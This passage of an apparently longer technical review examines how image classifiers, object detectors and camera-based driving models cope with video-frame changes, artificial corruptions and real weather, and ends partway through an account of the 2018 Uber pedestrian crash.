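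Ordinary fine-tuning on Samsung photos cut instability from the original network's roughly 15% to 7.22%, and the second picture cut it by a further 46%, to 3.91%. The 75% reduction seems to compare this best result with the original network, so it includes the gain from ordinary fine-tuning.

All ten results are close to multiples of 0.3 points, which suggests a test set of only about 330 pictures. If so, 7.22% is 24 unstable pictures, 3.91% is 13, and the two best results differ by one picture.

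The third row is probably the most useful for an app developer, because its method needs no photos from the other phone. Training with random changes to colour, brightness and compression lowered instability from 6.62% to 4.52%, or from about 22 pictures to 15. This is modest evidence that training on artificial changes can prepare a network for a phone whose photos it was not trained on.

### Twenty frames around an anchor

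Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2021), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, used frames from two collections of videos. They picked one frame at random from each video, called the anchor, and took the ten frames before it and the ten after, about a third of a second on either side. They did not require a model to classify the anchor correctly, so they report accuracy on the anchors as well as on their neighbours.

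Neighbouring frames can look quite different if the camera swings or the object moves fast. To build the test sets ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust, four trained reviewers therefore compared 71,660 pairs, each with an anchor frame and one neighbour. They marked a pair as dissimilar if there was significant motion, a changed background or a change in blur, or if a distinctive feature such as a dog's face was visible in only one of the frames. They saw one pair at a time, because people who watch a whole sequence tend to overlook large changes. A pair stayed in only if a strict majority considered the frames similar. That left 81% of the pairs, with 3,139 anchors and a median of 20 similar frames per anchor.

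The measure looks for the worst frame in each set:

worst-frame accuracy = 1 − (1/N) × sum over the N anchors of max over similar frames b of [f(b) is wrong]

The square bracket is 1 if the classifier f gets the frame wrong and 0 otherwise, so one misclassified frame fails the whole set. This makes the measure much stricter than a flip rate. A classifier with an independent 1% chance of error on each of 20 frames would fail on 18% of the sets.

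Worst-frame accuracy also depends on how the errors are spread across videos. With ten videos of ten frames each, a classifier that gets ten frames wrong has a worst-frame accuracy of 90% if all the errors fall in one video, but zero if each video has one error. Its accuracy over all frames is 90% in both cases.

The table shows some of the results on both sets.

| Classifier | ImageNet-Vid-Robust: anchors (%) | Worst frame (%) | YTBB-Robust: anchors (%) | Worst frame (%) |
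|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 67.5 | 52.5 | 57.0 | 43.8 |
| ResNet-50, also trained on noisy or compressed pictures | 68.8 | 53.2 | 62.3 | 45.7 |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned on video frames | 80.8 | 65.7 | 91.4 | 82.0 |
| ResNet-152, fine-tuned on video frames | 84.8 | 70.2 | 92.9 | 84.7 |
| CLIP | 95.3 | 89.2 | 95.2 | 88.5 |

Shankar and colleagues give median losses of 16 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 10 on YTBB-Robust. The YTBB-Robust figure looks low for individual classifiers. The 2019 version of *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* lists 60 classifiers for that dataset, and their median loss is about 15 points. Only the classifiers fine-tuned on the same kind of video and one trained to resist attacks lost less than 13 points.

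Dividing a classifier's loss by its accuracy on anchors gives the loss as a share of the anchors it got right. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, the fine-tuned ResNet-152 got 84.8% of anchors right and lost 14.6 points, so for at least 17% of its correct anchors, it got a similar frame within a third of a second wrong. For the ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet, the share is at least 22%. CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned pictures, did best, but its error rate still more than doubled, from 4.7% to 10.8%.

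Training directly against the worst frame did not work. It cut ResNet-50's accuracy loss on ImageNet-Vid-Robust from 15.1 to 6.4 points, but mainly because the network became more consistently wrong, with accuracy on anchor frames falling from 80.8% to 36.2%.

To test object detectors, Shankar and colleagues replaced each anchor frame with the neighbouring frame on which the detector did worst, and compared mean average precision (mAP) on the two sets. Three detectors lost 12.5, 14.0 and 15.7 points. Scoring only the position of the boxes, not their class, reduced the losses to 11.5, 12.4 and 10.6 points, so most of the drop comes from missing or badly placed boxes.

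### Real flips and frames that had changed too much

The reviewers' work makes it possible to estimate how much of the loss comes from frames on which the object had become hard to recognise. Shankar and colleagues computed the losses of the fine-tuned ResNet-152 with and without the rejected frames. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, the loss was 16.2 points before the review and 14.6 after it. On YTBB-Robust it was 10.0 points before and 8.2 after. (The paper prints 14.4 and 8.9 for the losses after review, but its own accuracies give 14.6 and 8.2.)

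Between 80 and 90% of the loss remained when only similar frames were left. The true share may be higher, because removing frames, even at random, improves a worst-of-20 measure by leaving fewer frames to fail on. This probably explains part of the improvement after the review.

The study also tested whether video compression caused the loss. Video files store some frames completely and others only as changes from their neighbours. Leaving out the completely stored frames hardly changed the loss (14.4 points instead of 14.6). Leaving out either of the other two kinds lowered it to 10.2 or 12.2, but those subsets are much smaller (415 and 699 anchors instead of 1,109). Compression may play some part but cannot explain most of the loss.

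### Why accurate models seem to link the two kinds of test

Filming and reviewing thousands of frames is expensive, while brightening or blurring pictures with software costs almost nothing. Engineers therefore want to know whether a model that handles artificial changes also handles natural ones.

Gu, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness*, concluded that some artificial changes to images are good stand-ins for the natural changes between video frames. They tested 24 classifiers on ten artificial changes, and also measured how often a classifier that was right on one video frame was right on a nearby one. Results on the video test had a correlation of 0.96 with results for changes in colour saturation, 0.95 for hue and 0.93 for brightness, but only 0.65 for Gaussian noise and 0.5 for Gaussian blur.

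However, more accurate classifiers usually do better on every test, and this alone can produce a high correlation. An invented example shows how.

| Classifier | Accuracy on clean pictures (%) | On brightened pictures (%) | On new photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 60 | 58 |
| B | 80 | 72 | 69 |
| C | 90 | 84 | 80 |
| D, like B but trained on brightened pictures | 80 | 79 | 69 |

The correlation between the last two columns is 0.94, but it comes from the differences in clean accuracy between A, B and C. D's special training gained seven points on brightened pictures and nothing on new photographs, so the correlation would mislead an engineer who hoped to improve B by training it on brightened pictures. The same problem could affect Gu and colleagues' 24 classifiers, because they fall into two groups. The 12 trained from scratch had accuracies of 72.5 to 80.4%, and the same designs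 pretrained on ImageNet had 83.9 to 88.7%.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, removed the effect of clean accuracy. They collected results for 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions and defined

effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted pictures − accuracy expected from clean accuracy

The expected accuracy comes from a line fitted to the results of 78 ordinary classifiers. In the invented example, A, B and C have an effective robustness of about zero on both tests, while D has +7 on brightened pictures and 0 on new photographs.

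For new photographs they used ImageNetV2, which some of the team had earlier helped to collect by repeating the procedure used for ImageNet's own test set. Among ordinary classifiers, clean accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. Among the remaining models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to artificial corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to attackers.

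AugMix cut ResNet-50's mean flip rate on ImageNet-P by about a third and, in Taori and colleagues' list, raised its average accuracy on corrupted pictures from 41.6% to 50.8%, but it made little difference on ImageNetV2. There, the AugMix network was half a point less accurate than expected from its clean accuracy, and the plain network was 0.8 points less accurate than expected. The large network with teacher and student training, which had the lowest mean flip rate on ImageNet-P, beat its expected accuracy by 1.1 points on ImageNetV2 and by 2.4 and 7.4 points on the worst video frames of the two sets by Shankar and colleagues. It had also learned from 300 million extra photographs, and extra data was the only remedy that helped on several kinds of natural change. Extra data didn't always help, though, and another network trained on the same 300 million photographs gained nothing on ImageNetV2.

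### Which artificial change goes with which natural one

Averages over many corruptions can hide useful pairs of artificial and natural changes. Taori and colleagues also calculated the correlation for each pair, again after allowing for clean accuracy. ObjectNet is a set of photographs of objects in unusual positions and places. Where there are two numbers, the first is for changes applied in memory and the second is for altered images read from stored files.

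| Artificial change | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | Worst frame, ImageNet-Vid-Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.34 / 0.56 | 0.11 / 0.48 | 0.29 / 0.22 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.27 / 0.41 | −0.07 / 0.40 | 0.47 / 0.26 |
| Gaussian noise | −0.01 / 0.08 | −0.13 / 0.00 | 0.68 / 0.71 |
| JPEG compression | 0.04 / 0.09 | −0.11 / 0.01 | 0.80 / 0.80 |
| Contrast | 0.15 / 0.26 | 0.07 / 0.28 | −0.61 / −0.61 |
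| Average of all corruptions | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

Models that handle noise and JPEG compression well tend to be steadier between video frames, but their results on these tests are barely related to their results on new photographs. Brightness and blur tests are somewhat better predictors for new photographs. Storing the altered pictures as files changes the correlation between brightness and ObjectNet results from 0.11 to 0.48, so small details of a test can decide whether it looks useful.

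Brightness results had a correlation of 0.93 with video results in Gu and colleagues' study, but only 0.22 to 0.29 in Taori and colleagues' study. Taori and colleagues attribute the difference to clean accuracy and to human review of the frames, which the earlier study did not have. They also cite a network trained on pictures with altered saturation. It lost only one point of accuracy when the saturation changed, compared with 12 for an ordinary network, but on video frames it lost 18 points and the ordinary network lost 19.

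The high values in the last column don't show how to make predictions on video steadier either. Networks trained to resist attacks probably account for much of the link with noise and JPEG compression. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, they lose on average 6.7 points less accuracy between video frames than expected. But this training lowers accuracy so much that ResNet-50 networks trained this way were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the worst frames than those trained without it.

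Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, asked which mixture of corruptions works best. They sorted 40 corruptions into six categories by checking whether training on one corruption helps against another. Five categories are roughly spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained damage such as noise, and colour; the sixth is a mixture. Across 21 classifiers, the results for two corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 if they were from the same category and 0.10 if they were from different categories. A test made up mostly of different kinds of noise therefore measures much the same thing several times.

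They then compared random selections of corruptions with five sets of natural or unusual pictures, including ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and a set of sketches. Six corruptions from two categories had an average correlation of 0.668 with the results on those sets, compared with 0.716 for six corruptions from six different categories and 0.748 for three from each category. The average was 0.702 for ImageNet-C and 0.650 for ImageNet-P. ImageNet-P's mean flip rate correlated very strongly with the results on ImageNetV2 (0.920) but only weakly with those on artistic renditions of objects (0.437).

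These figures are much higher than Taori and colleagues' 0.24, probably because Laugros and colleagues compare plain drops in accuracy. They write that this comparison requires classifiers with similar clean accuracy and that theirs qualify. Yet their set includes a ResNet-50 trained against attacks and a large network trained on Instagram pictures. Taori and colleagues list clean accuracies of 62.4% and 84.2% for networks matching these descriptions. More accurate networks usually lose less accuracy on natural pictures and have lower mean flip rates, so the 0.920 may mostly reflect differences in clean accuracy. The finding that a varied, balanced mixture beats a lopsided one is more reliable, because every mixture was tested on the same classifiers.

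### Street scenes in real snow, fog and darkness

Artificial corruptions that reliably stood in for real ones would save the most work in driving, because testers can't schedule bad weather. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested models trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, to assign a class such as "road" or "person" to every pixel. They tested the models on the same kind of scenes with 15 artificial corruptions, and on real pictures of similar streets at night and in rain, snow and fog.

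| Artificial change | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Artificial snow predicted the models' results in real snow better than any other corruption did, although it doesn't look like real snow to a person. Artificial frost predicted results in real fog better than artificial fog did, so choosing a corruption by its name or appearance is unreliable. The weak result for brightness is less surprising, because the standard brightness corruption makes pictures lighter, whereas night makes them darker.

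Agnihotri and colleagues go too far in concluding that researchers need not collect real pictures of bad conditions. Their correlations do not control for clean accuracy, so a set of models ranging from old and weak to new and strong could give 0.759 without any special link between artificial and real weather. A fairer test would compute effective robustness for both kinds of picture, as Taori and colleagues did. The fog and night figures are also too low to justify skipping real fog and real darkness.

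Clean accuracy can also distort comparisons in the opposite direction. *GRAPE-Bench* (2026) tested 23 open models on clean and damaged versions of the same videos. When dirt or drops on glass blocked part of the view, accuracy fell by 27.1 points on the simplest questions but by only 14.0 on the hardest. The smaller drop probably reflects lower accuracy on the clean videos, which left less room for a fall, rather than steadier answers.

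Comparing correlations across studies is harder still, because benchmarks often use the same names for corruptions they build differently, as *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) points out. One remedy is to match artificial weather to real weather before testing. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for programs that count people in crowds, adjusts its artificial rain and snow until selected statistics of the pictures fall within the range of real rainy and snowy photographs. This checks only how the pictures look, so finding out whether the program that copes best with artificial rain also copes best with real rain still requires running the same programs on both.

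## Driving systems tested with altered camera images

In a car, a flip matters only if it changes how the car brakes or steers. Researchers test this in two ways. In a test on recorded images, they run the model on images recorded while somebody else drove and compare its outputs with the correct ones. In a closed-loop test, usually in a simulator, the model's outputs steer the vehicle and so determine the next images it sees. The two kinds of test often give different results.

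### One lost frame or one lost second

Suppose a car drives towards a stationary car for 30 seconds while its camera takes 30 pictures a second, 900 in all. Detectors A and B both find the stationary car in every frame of the unaltered video. In the altered video, A misses it in one frame of every thirty, while B misses it only in 30 consecutive frames, or one second. Both have a flip rate of 30 in 900, or 3.3%. Counting changes between neighbouring frames even makes B look better, because A's output changes about 60 times and B's only twice.

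To see what each detector does to braking, one needs the stopping distance. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, use a simple formula for it:

stopping distance in metres = v · r / 3.6 + v² / (250 · f)

Here v is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the grip of the road, about 0.75 for dry asphalt. At 50 km/h with a reaction time of one second, the car needs 13.9 + 13.3 = 27.2 metres to stop.

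Suppose the system should start to react when a stationary car is 35 metres away. If detector A misses the car in that frame, the reaction starts a thirtieth of a second late. The moving car travels an extra 0.5 metres and still stops seven metres short of the stationary one. If detector B's gap begins at that moment, the moving car travels an extra 13.9 metres and hits the stationary car at about 34 km/h. The same gap at a distance of 100 metres doesn't cause a collision. On a wet road with a grip of 0.25, the stopping distance is 54 metres, so the gap has to end earlier for the car to stop in time.

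A and B have the same flip rate, but a tracker that fills in two or three missing frames would hide all of A's misses and almost none of B's.

### How well recorded images predict driving

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 networks to steer a car by imitating an automatic expert driver in CARLA, a simulator with towns, traffic and weather. The team measured each network's steering error on recorded drives, then let it steer on 25 trips and counted how many it completed.

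Among the better half of the networks, the average squared error on recordings had an absolute correlation of only 0.39 with the share of completed trips. These recordings came from the front camera while the expert drove without mistakes. The correlation rose to 0.54 when the recordings included disturbances that the expert had to correct, and to 0.77 with two additional cameras pointing sideways. This is probably because an expert's drive contains few views from a car that has drifted towards the kerb, which a network that steers itself soon encounters.

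Two of the networks had similar average errors on recordings, but one crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction, while the other completed most trips. An average over many frames hides a single large error in a bend. Codevilla and colleagues found the same problem in models that had to choose between accelerating, braking, turning left and turning right on real dashcam videos. The best model was right on 83.3% of all frames and the worst on 78.0%, but on frames with turns they were right on 50.7% and 32.4%.

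Codevilla and colleagues also note that errors that vary randomly from frame to frame make the car wobble around its path, whereas a constant error in one direction eventually causes a crash. This distinction applies directly to flips. To capture it, they tried a measure that adds up errors over successive frames, but it predicted driving performance no better than the plain absolute error did. This result doesn't refute their point, because the recorded car stays on its path whatever the network outputs, so the measure never includes how the network responds to its own drift.

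Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, studied networks that steer from a front camera and counted a safety violation when the car strayed 1.5 metres or more from the centre of its lane. If a network left the car pointing one degree to the left at 50 km/h, the car would drift 24 centimetres per second and reach that limit in about six seconds, unless the network corrected its course. On recorded images, the same network would show a steady error of about one degree, which looks harmless.

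Large errors on recorded images always led to severe violations in the simulator, but many violations occurred without any large error on recordings. A test on recorded images can therefore show that a steering network is bad, but a good result is weak evidence that it is safe. In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) added a third network and ran more than 700 scenarios, which took about 350 hours of simulation. They looked for conditions, such as certain roads or weather, in which the two kinds of test agree reliably enough for engineers to skip the simulator, but found none where the probability of agreement was higher than 71%.

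More recent results are hardly better. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) compared 82 driving models on 36 longer routes in CARLA. Its main measure, the driving score, is the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for collisions and other infractions. The table gives the absolute values of the correlations.

| Error on recorded images | Share of trips completed (Codevilla and colleagues) | Driving score (Aich and colleagues) |
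|---|---|---|
| Average squared steering error | 0.39 | – |
| Average absolute steering error | 0.61 | – |
| Share of frames with the wrong choice of left, straight or right | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Share of frames with an error above a tenth of the correct angle | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Error weighted by the model's uncertainty | – | 0.69 |

The last row is Aich and colleagues' own measure, which is related to a flip test. They use dropout to get several outputs for each image, and the measure counts errors more heavily on images where those outputs have high variance. It reached 0.69, a modest gain over the 0.61 of the best earlier measure. The team also optimised the weights in the formula, and if they did so on the same 82 models, 0.69 is too high.

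This measure has the same weakness as every flip rate. A network that gives the same output on every pass has zero variance, so its errors get no weight. Applying the error weights from one network to all the others avoids this problem, and the correlation was then 0.67 or 0.73, depending on the network. This suggests that instability helps find the difficult frames, on which the tester then has to measure errors.

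### Which altered images made simulated cars fail

A closed-loop test can also use altered images. The program intercepts each camera picture, alters it and passes it on to the driving model, which then steers the simulated car. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, built a library for this and tested most of its alterations. Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco (2026), in *PerturbationDrive*, describe an extended version, which has 38 static alterations in eight groups:

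- noise: Gaussian, Poisson, speckle, scattered bright and dark pixels, and JPEG artefacts;
- blur: defocus, motion, zoom, Gaussian and simple averaging;
- weather and light: frosted glass, snow, fog, brightness and contrast;
- distortion: elastic warping, pixelation, blending of image regions and sharpening;
- geometry: slanting, scaling, shifting, rotation and reflection;
- drawn patterns: splatter, dotted lines, zigzags, outlines and black rectangles;
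- colour: false colours, scrambling, contrast equalisation, white balance, greyscale, saturation and fewer colour levels;
- pictures restyled by an image generator, in two ways.

Version 2026 adds effects that move from frame to frame, such as rain streaks and drops sliding down the lens. It can also alter only the pixels the driving model relies on most.

Each static alteration has five evenly spaced levels of strength. To set the maximum, three assessors independently increased the strength until they could no longer tell from the picture what a driver should do, and the team chose a value just below the point on which they agreed. These limits are much rougher than those of Hu and colleagues, who used about 2,000 participants for a similar purpose. The upper levels are far stronger than a 10% change in brightness and count as corruptions rather than mild perturbations.

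Leonhard and colleagues ran 2,450 simulations (49 alterations at five levels on ten roads) to rank the alterations by their effect, so that a search program can look for dangerous combinations of road and alteration. They describe the ranking's purpose and method but don't report failure rates. The failure results come from the 2025 experiment by Lambertenghi and colleagues.

That experiment used DAVE-2, a small network that turns each camera picture directly into steering and accelerator commands. The team trained it separately for two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car, which imitates a 1:16-scale radio-controlled car. On unaltered images, the network completed all ten test roads in both simulators. The team then ran each alteration at five levels on every road, for a total of 50 runs per simulator. A run failed if the car left its lane or took longer than 200 seconds. The team left out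 zoom blur because it took 96 milliseconds per picture to compute and the simulator allows only 33.

They also tested SegFormer, a network that assigns a class to every pixel, on a fixed set of computer-generated street scenes. The score is the overlap between predicted and true areas, averaged over the classes, and a perfect score is 1. The table shows some of the results.

| Alteration | Overlap on fixed images (0.66 without alteration) | Udacity: failed runs out of 50 | Donkey Car: failed runs out of 50 |
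|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 0.58 | 3 | 3 |
| Brightness | 0.66 | 4 | 2 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.43 | 7 | 1 |
| Scattered bright and dark pixels | 0.41 | 2 | 0 |
| JPEG artefacts | 0.59 | 17 | 1 |
| Fog | 0.56 | 23 | 5 |
| Snow | 0.64 | 35 | 2 |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 5 | 24 |
| Increased saturation | 0.65 | 16 | 27 |
| False colours | 0.50 | 38 | 9 |
| Shifted picture | not tested | 40 | 18 |

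Brightness, blur and noise caused few failures, even though the runs included strong levels. Snow hardly changed the overlap on fixed images but made the Udacity car fail in 35 of 50 runs. Scattered bright and dark pixels changed the overlap much more but caused few failures. Across the 31 alterations used in all three tests, the correlation between the overlap and the success rate, calculated from the published averages, was 0.09 for Udacity and −0.15 for Donkey Car. These correlations do not isolate the effect of closing the loop, because SegFormer and DAVE-2 are different networks with different tasks.

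Success rates also differed between the two simulators, with a correlation of only 0.35 over the 33 alterations tested in both. The Udacity car failed in 26% of runs and the Donkey Car in 15%. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the Udacity car moves by wheel friction, while the Donkey Car simulator calculates the car's position directly from the commands. The separately trained networks probably contribute too.

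Gaussian noise and fog caused different kinds of failure. With Gaussian noise in Udacity, the car's sideways movement was about 16 times as strong as on clean images, but only two runs ended off the road and five ran out of time. With fog, the sideways movement was weaker, yet all 23 failures were cars leaving the road. This fits the idea that random errors make a car wobble and lasting ones push it off course. But the pattern is not general, because motion blur, which involves no random noise, caused as much wobbling as Gaussian noise and no departures from the road. The team measured wobbling only on successful runs.

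In a second experiment, Lambertenghi and colleagues trained DAVE-2 further on altered images from two extra roads, then tested it in weather generated by the Udacity simulator. They report using 15 test roads, but their percentages and failure counts fit 14, so the table gives the number of roads completed out of 14.

| Simulated weather | Before further training | After further training |
|---|---|---|
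| Clear | 9 | 11 |
| Fog | 2 | 8 |
| Rain | 6 | 11 |
| Snow | 5 | 11 |
| Starry night | 3 | 11 |
| Dark and overcast | 7 | 12 |

For dark and overcast weather, the paper reports a 5% success rate before training and an improvement of 80 percentage points. Its count of seven failures implies a starting rate of 50%, so the real improvement was about 35 points and fog was the hardest condition. The gains are still large, but some may come from the extra roads, because the network also improved in clear weather and the experiment had no network trained on the same roads with unaltered images. The steering also became less smooth, with sideways movement in clear weather rising from 2.3% to 5.2% of the lane width.

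### A stop sign with a fluctuating score

Two studies from February 2026 tested object detectors for driving without having them control a car. Vassilev and colleagues, most of whom work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, measured how a detector's score fluctuates as a car approaches a stop sign. In *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, Pettersen and Zhu (2026) measured whether detection still works on single images, so their results don't show flicker over time.

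Vassilev and colleagues drove a simulated car towards the sign at a constant 30 miles per hour and ran five detectors on the camera images. They set any score below 0.20 to zero and averaged the five scores. For a safe approach, the average had to reach 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres from the sign (the stopping distance on a dry road) and not fall below 0.75 afterwards.

They ran 972 combinations of weather, sun position and objects hiding the sign, then 1,056 more extreme ones. Thick fog and a low sun had the greatest effect. When an ambulance partly hid the sign in clear weather, the average score was near zero at the stopping distance and passed 0.75 only at about 13.5 metres. With the same ambulance at night in rain, the average score rose to 0.68, fell to 0.55 three metres further on, and reached 0.75 at about 12.5 metres.

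The stop sign in the case that the study presents as sun glare also had altered contrast, texture and colour. This case can be compared with the one showing the same altered sign in bright daylight.

| Distance to the sign (m) | Average score, high sun | Average score, low sun ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 40.55 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 25.55 (stopping distance) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 19.55 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| 16.55 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

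In both cases the average also dipped to 0.15 or 0.20 at around 30 metres and became steady only at about 8 metres, so most of the fluctuation came from the altered sign rather than the sun. The listed setting puts the sun 10 degrees below the horizon, which elsewhere in the study means night. In another case, with the altered sign, thick fog and a low sun, the sign was detected late, with little flicker beforehand. The average was 0.02 at the stopping distance and reached 0.75 only at 11 to 12 metres.

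With a threshold of 0.75, the decision in the low-sun case flips three times. It turns on near 19.55 metres, off by 16.55 metres and on for good at about 8 metres. At 30 miles per hour, the car travels from 19.55 to 8 metres in less than 0.9 seconds. By then it is already too close to stop comfortably, so the late start matters more than the flips.

The averaging can exaggerate changes. If four detectors score 0.93 and the fifth falls from 0.21 to 0.19, the average drops from 0.79 to 0.74, below the threshold, because the rule turns 0.19 into zero. A working car would probably not combine detectors this way. The examples are also weak evidence of how often such failures happen, since Vassilev and colleagues selected them to illustrate particular problems and describe a significant portion of the scenarios as robust.

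They repeated the test with a real car and a person standing partly in front of the sign. At 10 miles per hour, the average stayed above 0.75 from about 28 metres, fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 metres and recovered at about 7 metres. At 25 miles per hour, the average was close to zero at the stopping distance of 19 metres and passed 0.75 only at about 13 metres. These are two drives under human control, but they show that flicker and late detection also occur outside the simulator.

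### How much fog before the first flip

Pettersen and Zhu added artificial weather or lighting to 100 pictures, 60 of them from dashcams, in steps of 2.5% of the maximum strength. For each picture they recorded the strength at the first flip, which is the first strength at which the detector predicted a different class than on the clean picture or its box no longer overlapped enough with the box on the clean picture. The table gives the average as a percentage of the maximum.

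| Change | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv11s | YOLOv5s | Detectron2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 70.0 | 61.1 | 59.0 | 54.2 |
| Rain | 62.1 | 40.2 | 39.4 | 40.4 |
| Snow | 36.5 | 15.1 | 19.3 | 12.5 |
| Brightening | 100.0 | 25.0 | 24.0 | 16.5 |
| Darkening | 98.8 | 90.5 | 88.6 | 88.5 |
| Average of all seven changes | 71.9 | 43.5 | 43.0 | 39.6 |

The average also includes shadow and sun flare. YOLOv11s, the newer of the two YOLO models, was only half a point better than YOLOv5s overall and worse in snow and shadow.

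Pettersen and Zhu conclude that one can expect Faster R-CNN to fail in fog above 70%. That figure is an average with a standard deviation of 18 points, so the detector's output changed on many pictures in much thinner fog. A safety limit would have to be near the lower end of that range. The study also used only the best-recognised object in each picture, which is usually not the distant pedestrian that a driver needs to know about.

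The scale is uneven. The scores of all four detectors fell sharply as snow increased from 0 to 2.5%, then rose again as it became heavier. The program that draws the snow probably caused the drop, since every detector's score fell at the same point.

### Artificial fog and darkness against the real thing

The four detectors' predictions didn't change until the images were darkened by about 90%, but this doesn't show that the detectors would work at night. The detector that Taylor and colleagues tested on dashcam videos missed many more objects at night than on clear days at the same threshold. The comparison isn't exact, because the detectors and measures differ. But a darkened daytime photo still has daytime sharpness and even lighting, whereas a real night adds headlights, reflections, sensor noise and motion blur.

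In tests by Agnihotri and colleagues, results in artificial fog were also a poor guide to results in real fog. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the CARLA simulator's images are not photorealistic, its weather is simplified, and its cameras stay sharp at speeds that would blur a real camera's images.

Ul Haq and colleagues reached a more encouraging result when they compared simulated pictures with real recordings. Their steering networks made errors of a similar size on both, and the researchers concluded that simulated pictures can replace real ones for such tests. However, the real recordings were all made in sunshine, so the result supports this conclusion only for clear days, not for fog, snow or darkness.

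Pettersen and Zhu tested a student racing team's models for detecting cones beside a track. After training on artificial bad weather, predictions first flipped at an average weather strength of 89.6%, up from 83.9%. The gain was largest for sun flare, from 65% to 92.5%. In snow, every version with extra training did worse than the original. Adding real photographs of bad weather to the training brought no further gain. But the test used only artificial weather, made with the same operations as in training, so it could not have revealed a benefit in real rain or fog.

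### Simulated cars and physical cars

A closed-loop test in a simulator leaves open whether a real car would behave in the same way. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, compared complete driving systems in virtual and physical environments and found a measurable gap, which casts doubt on whether results transfer from one to the other. Lambertenghi (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, split the step from simulator to road into four settings:

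1. a simulation of everything, with only the driving software being real;
2. a real vehicle combined with a simulated environment;
3. a mixture of real and virtual surroundings;
4. a fully real test.

The experiment used a small vehicle with a camera and a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. It separately examined differences in how the vehicle moves, what its sensors detect and how it behaves as a result. This separation is useful for image tests because, if a simulated car and a real one react differently to fog, the cause may be a difference in how the fog looks or in how the tyres and brakes respond to the same command.

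Aich and colleagues also tried their error measure on physical vehicles smaller than a full-sized car. In a controlled indoor setting with traffic lights and crossing toy robots, it predicted driving performance better than the other measures did. On longer outdoor routes across a pedestrian plaza, the plain average error correlated more strongly with the driving score than their measure did. So a measure that works well in simulation and indoors may lose its advantage on uneven ground with real pedestrians.

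### What the rest of the car absorbs

Most of these experiments tested only a camera and a network. DAVE-2 has no radar, map or tracker, so an altered picture directly changes the steering command. In a more complete system, other parts can compensate. Radar or lidar may still measure an obstacle that the camera misses, a tracker may fill a short gap in detections, and a planner that slows the car when it strays from its lane gives the network more time to recover. The expert controller that Lambertenghi and colleagues used to collect training data similarly reduces the accelerator when the car is far from the centre.

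Other sensors and stored maps don't remove the problem completely. Heavy rain disturbs lidar as well as cameras, as Vassilev and colleagues note, so sensors can fail together. Their test car carried lidar and radar, but they analysed only the camera images, so the experiment does not show how much those sensors would have helped. Lidar also can't determine what a partly covered painted sign means from its shape alone. A stored map can include permanent stop signs, but not temporary ones at roadworks or those that fold out from school buses.

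A planner can also make a flip worse. Vassilev and colleagues warn that a sudden fall in the score could make the system stop braking. In their drive at 10 miles per hour, the average score was low for about three metres, which lasted more than a second because the driver had slowed to about 5 miles per hour. The tracker by Taherin and colleagues would not have covered this gap, because it keeps reporting a lost object for only 0.4 seconds.

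## Two road investigations: a label that kept changing, and cameras that lost sight of the road

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's software kept changing her label in the seconds before the crash, and with each change it discarded its record of where she had been. Unlike in an image-perturbation test, nobody had altered the images. The road was dry and lit by street lamps, and the car carried a lidar and eight radars as well as eleven cameras.

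### The labels, second by second

The car, a modified Volvo SUV, was driving itself at about 45 mph (72 km/h), with an operator in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. Its software classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", which meant unknown. The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away. All later labels came from the lidar.

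| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | In the car's way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none | no |
| 5.2 | other | stationary | no |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary | no |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left | no |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches several times between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and along the left lane | no |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary | no |
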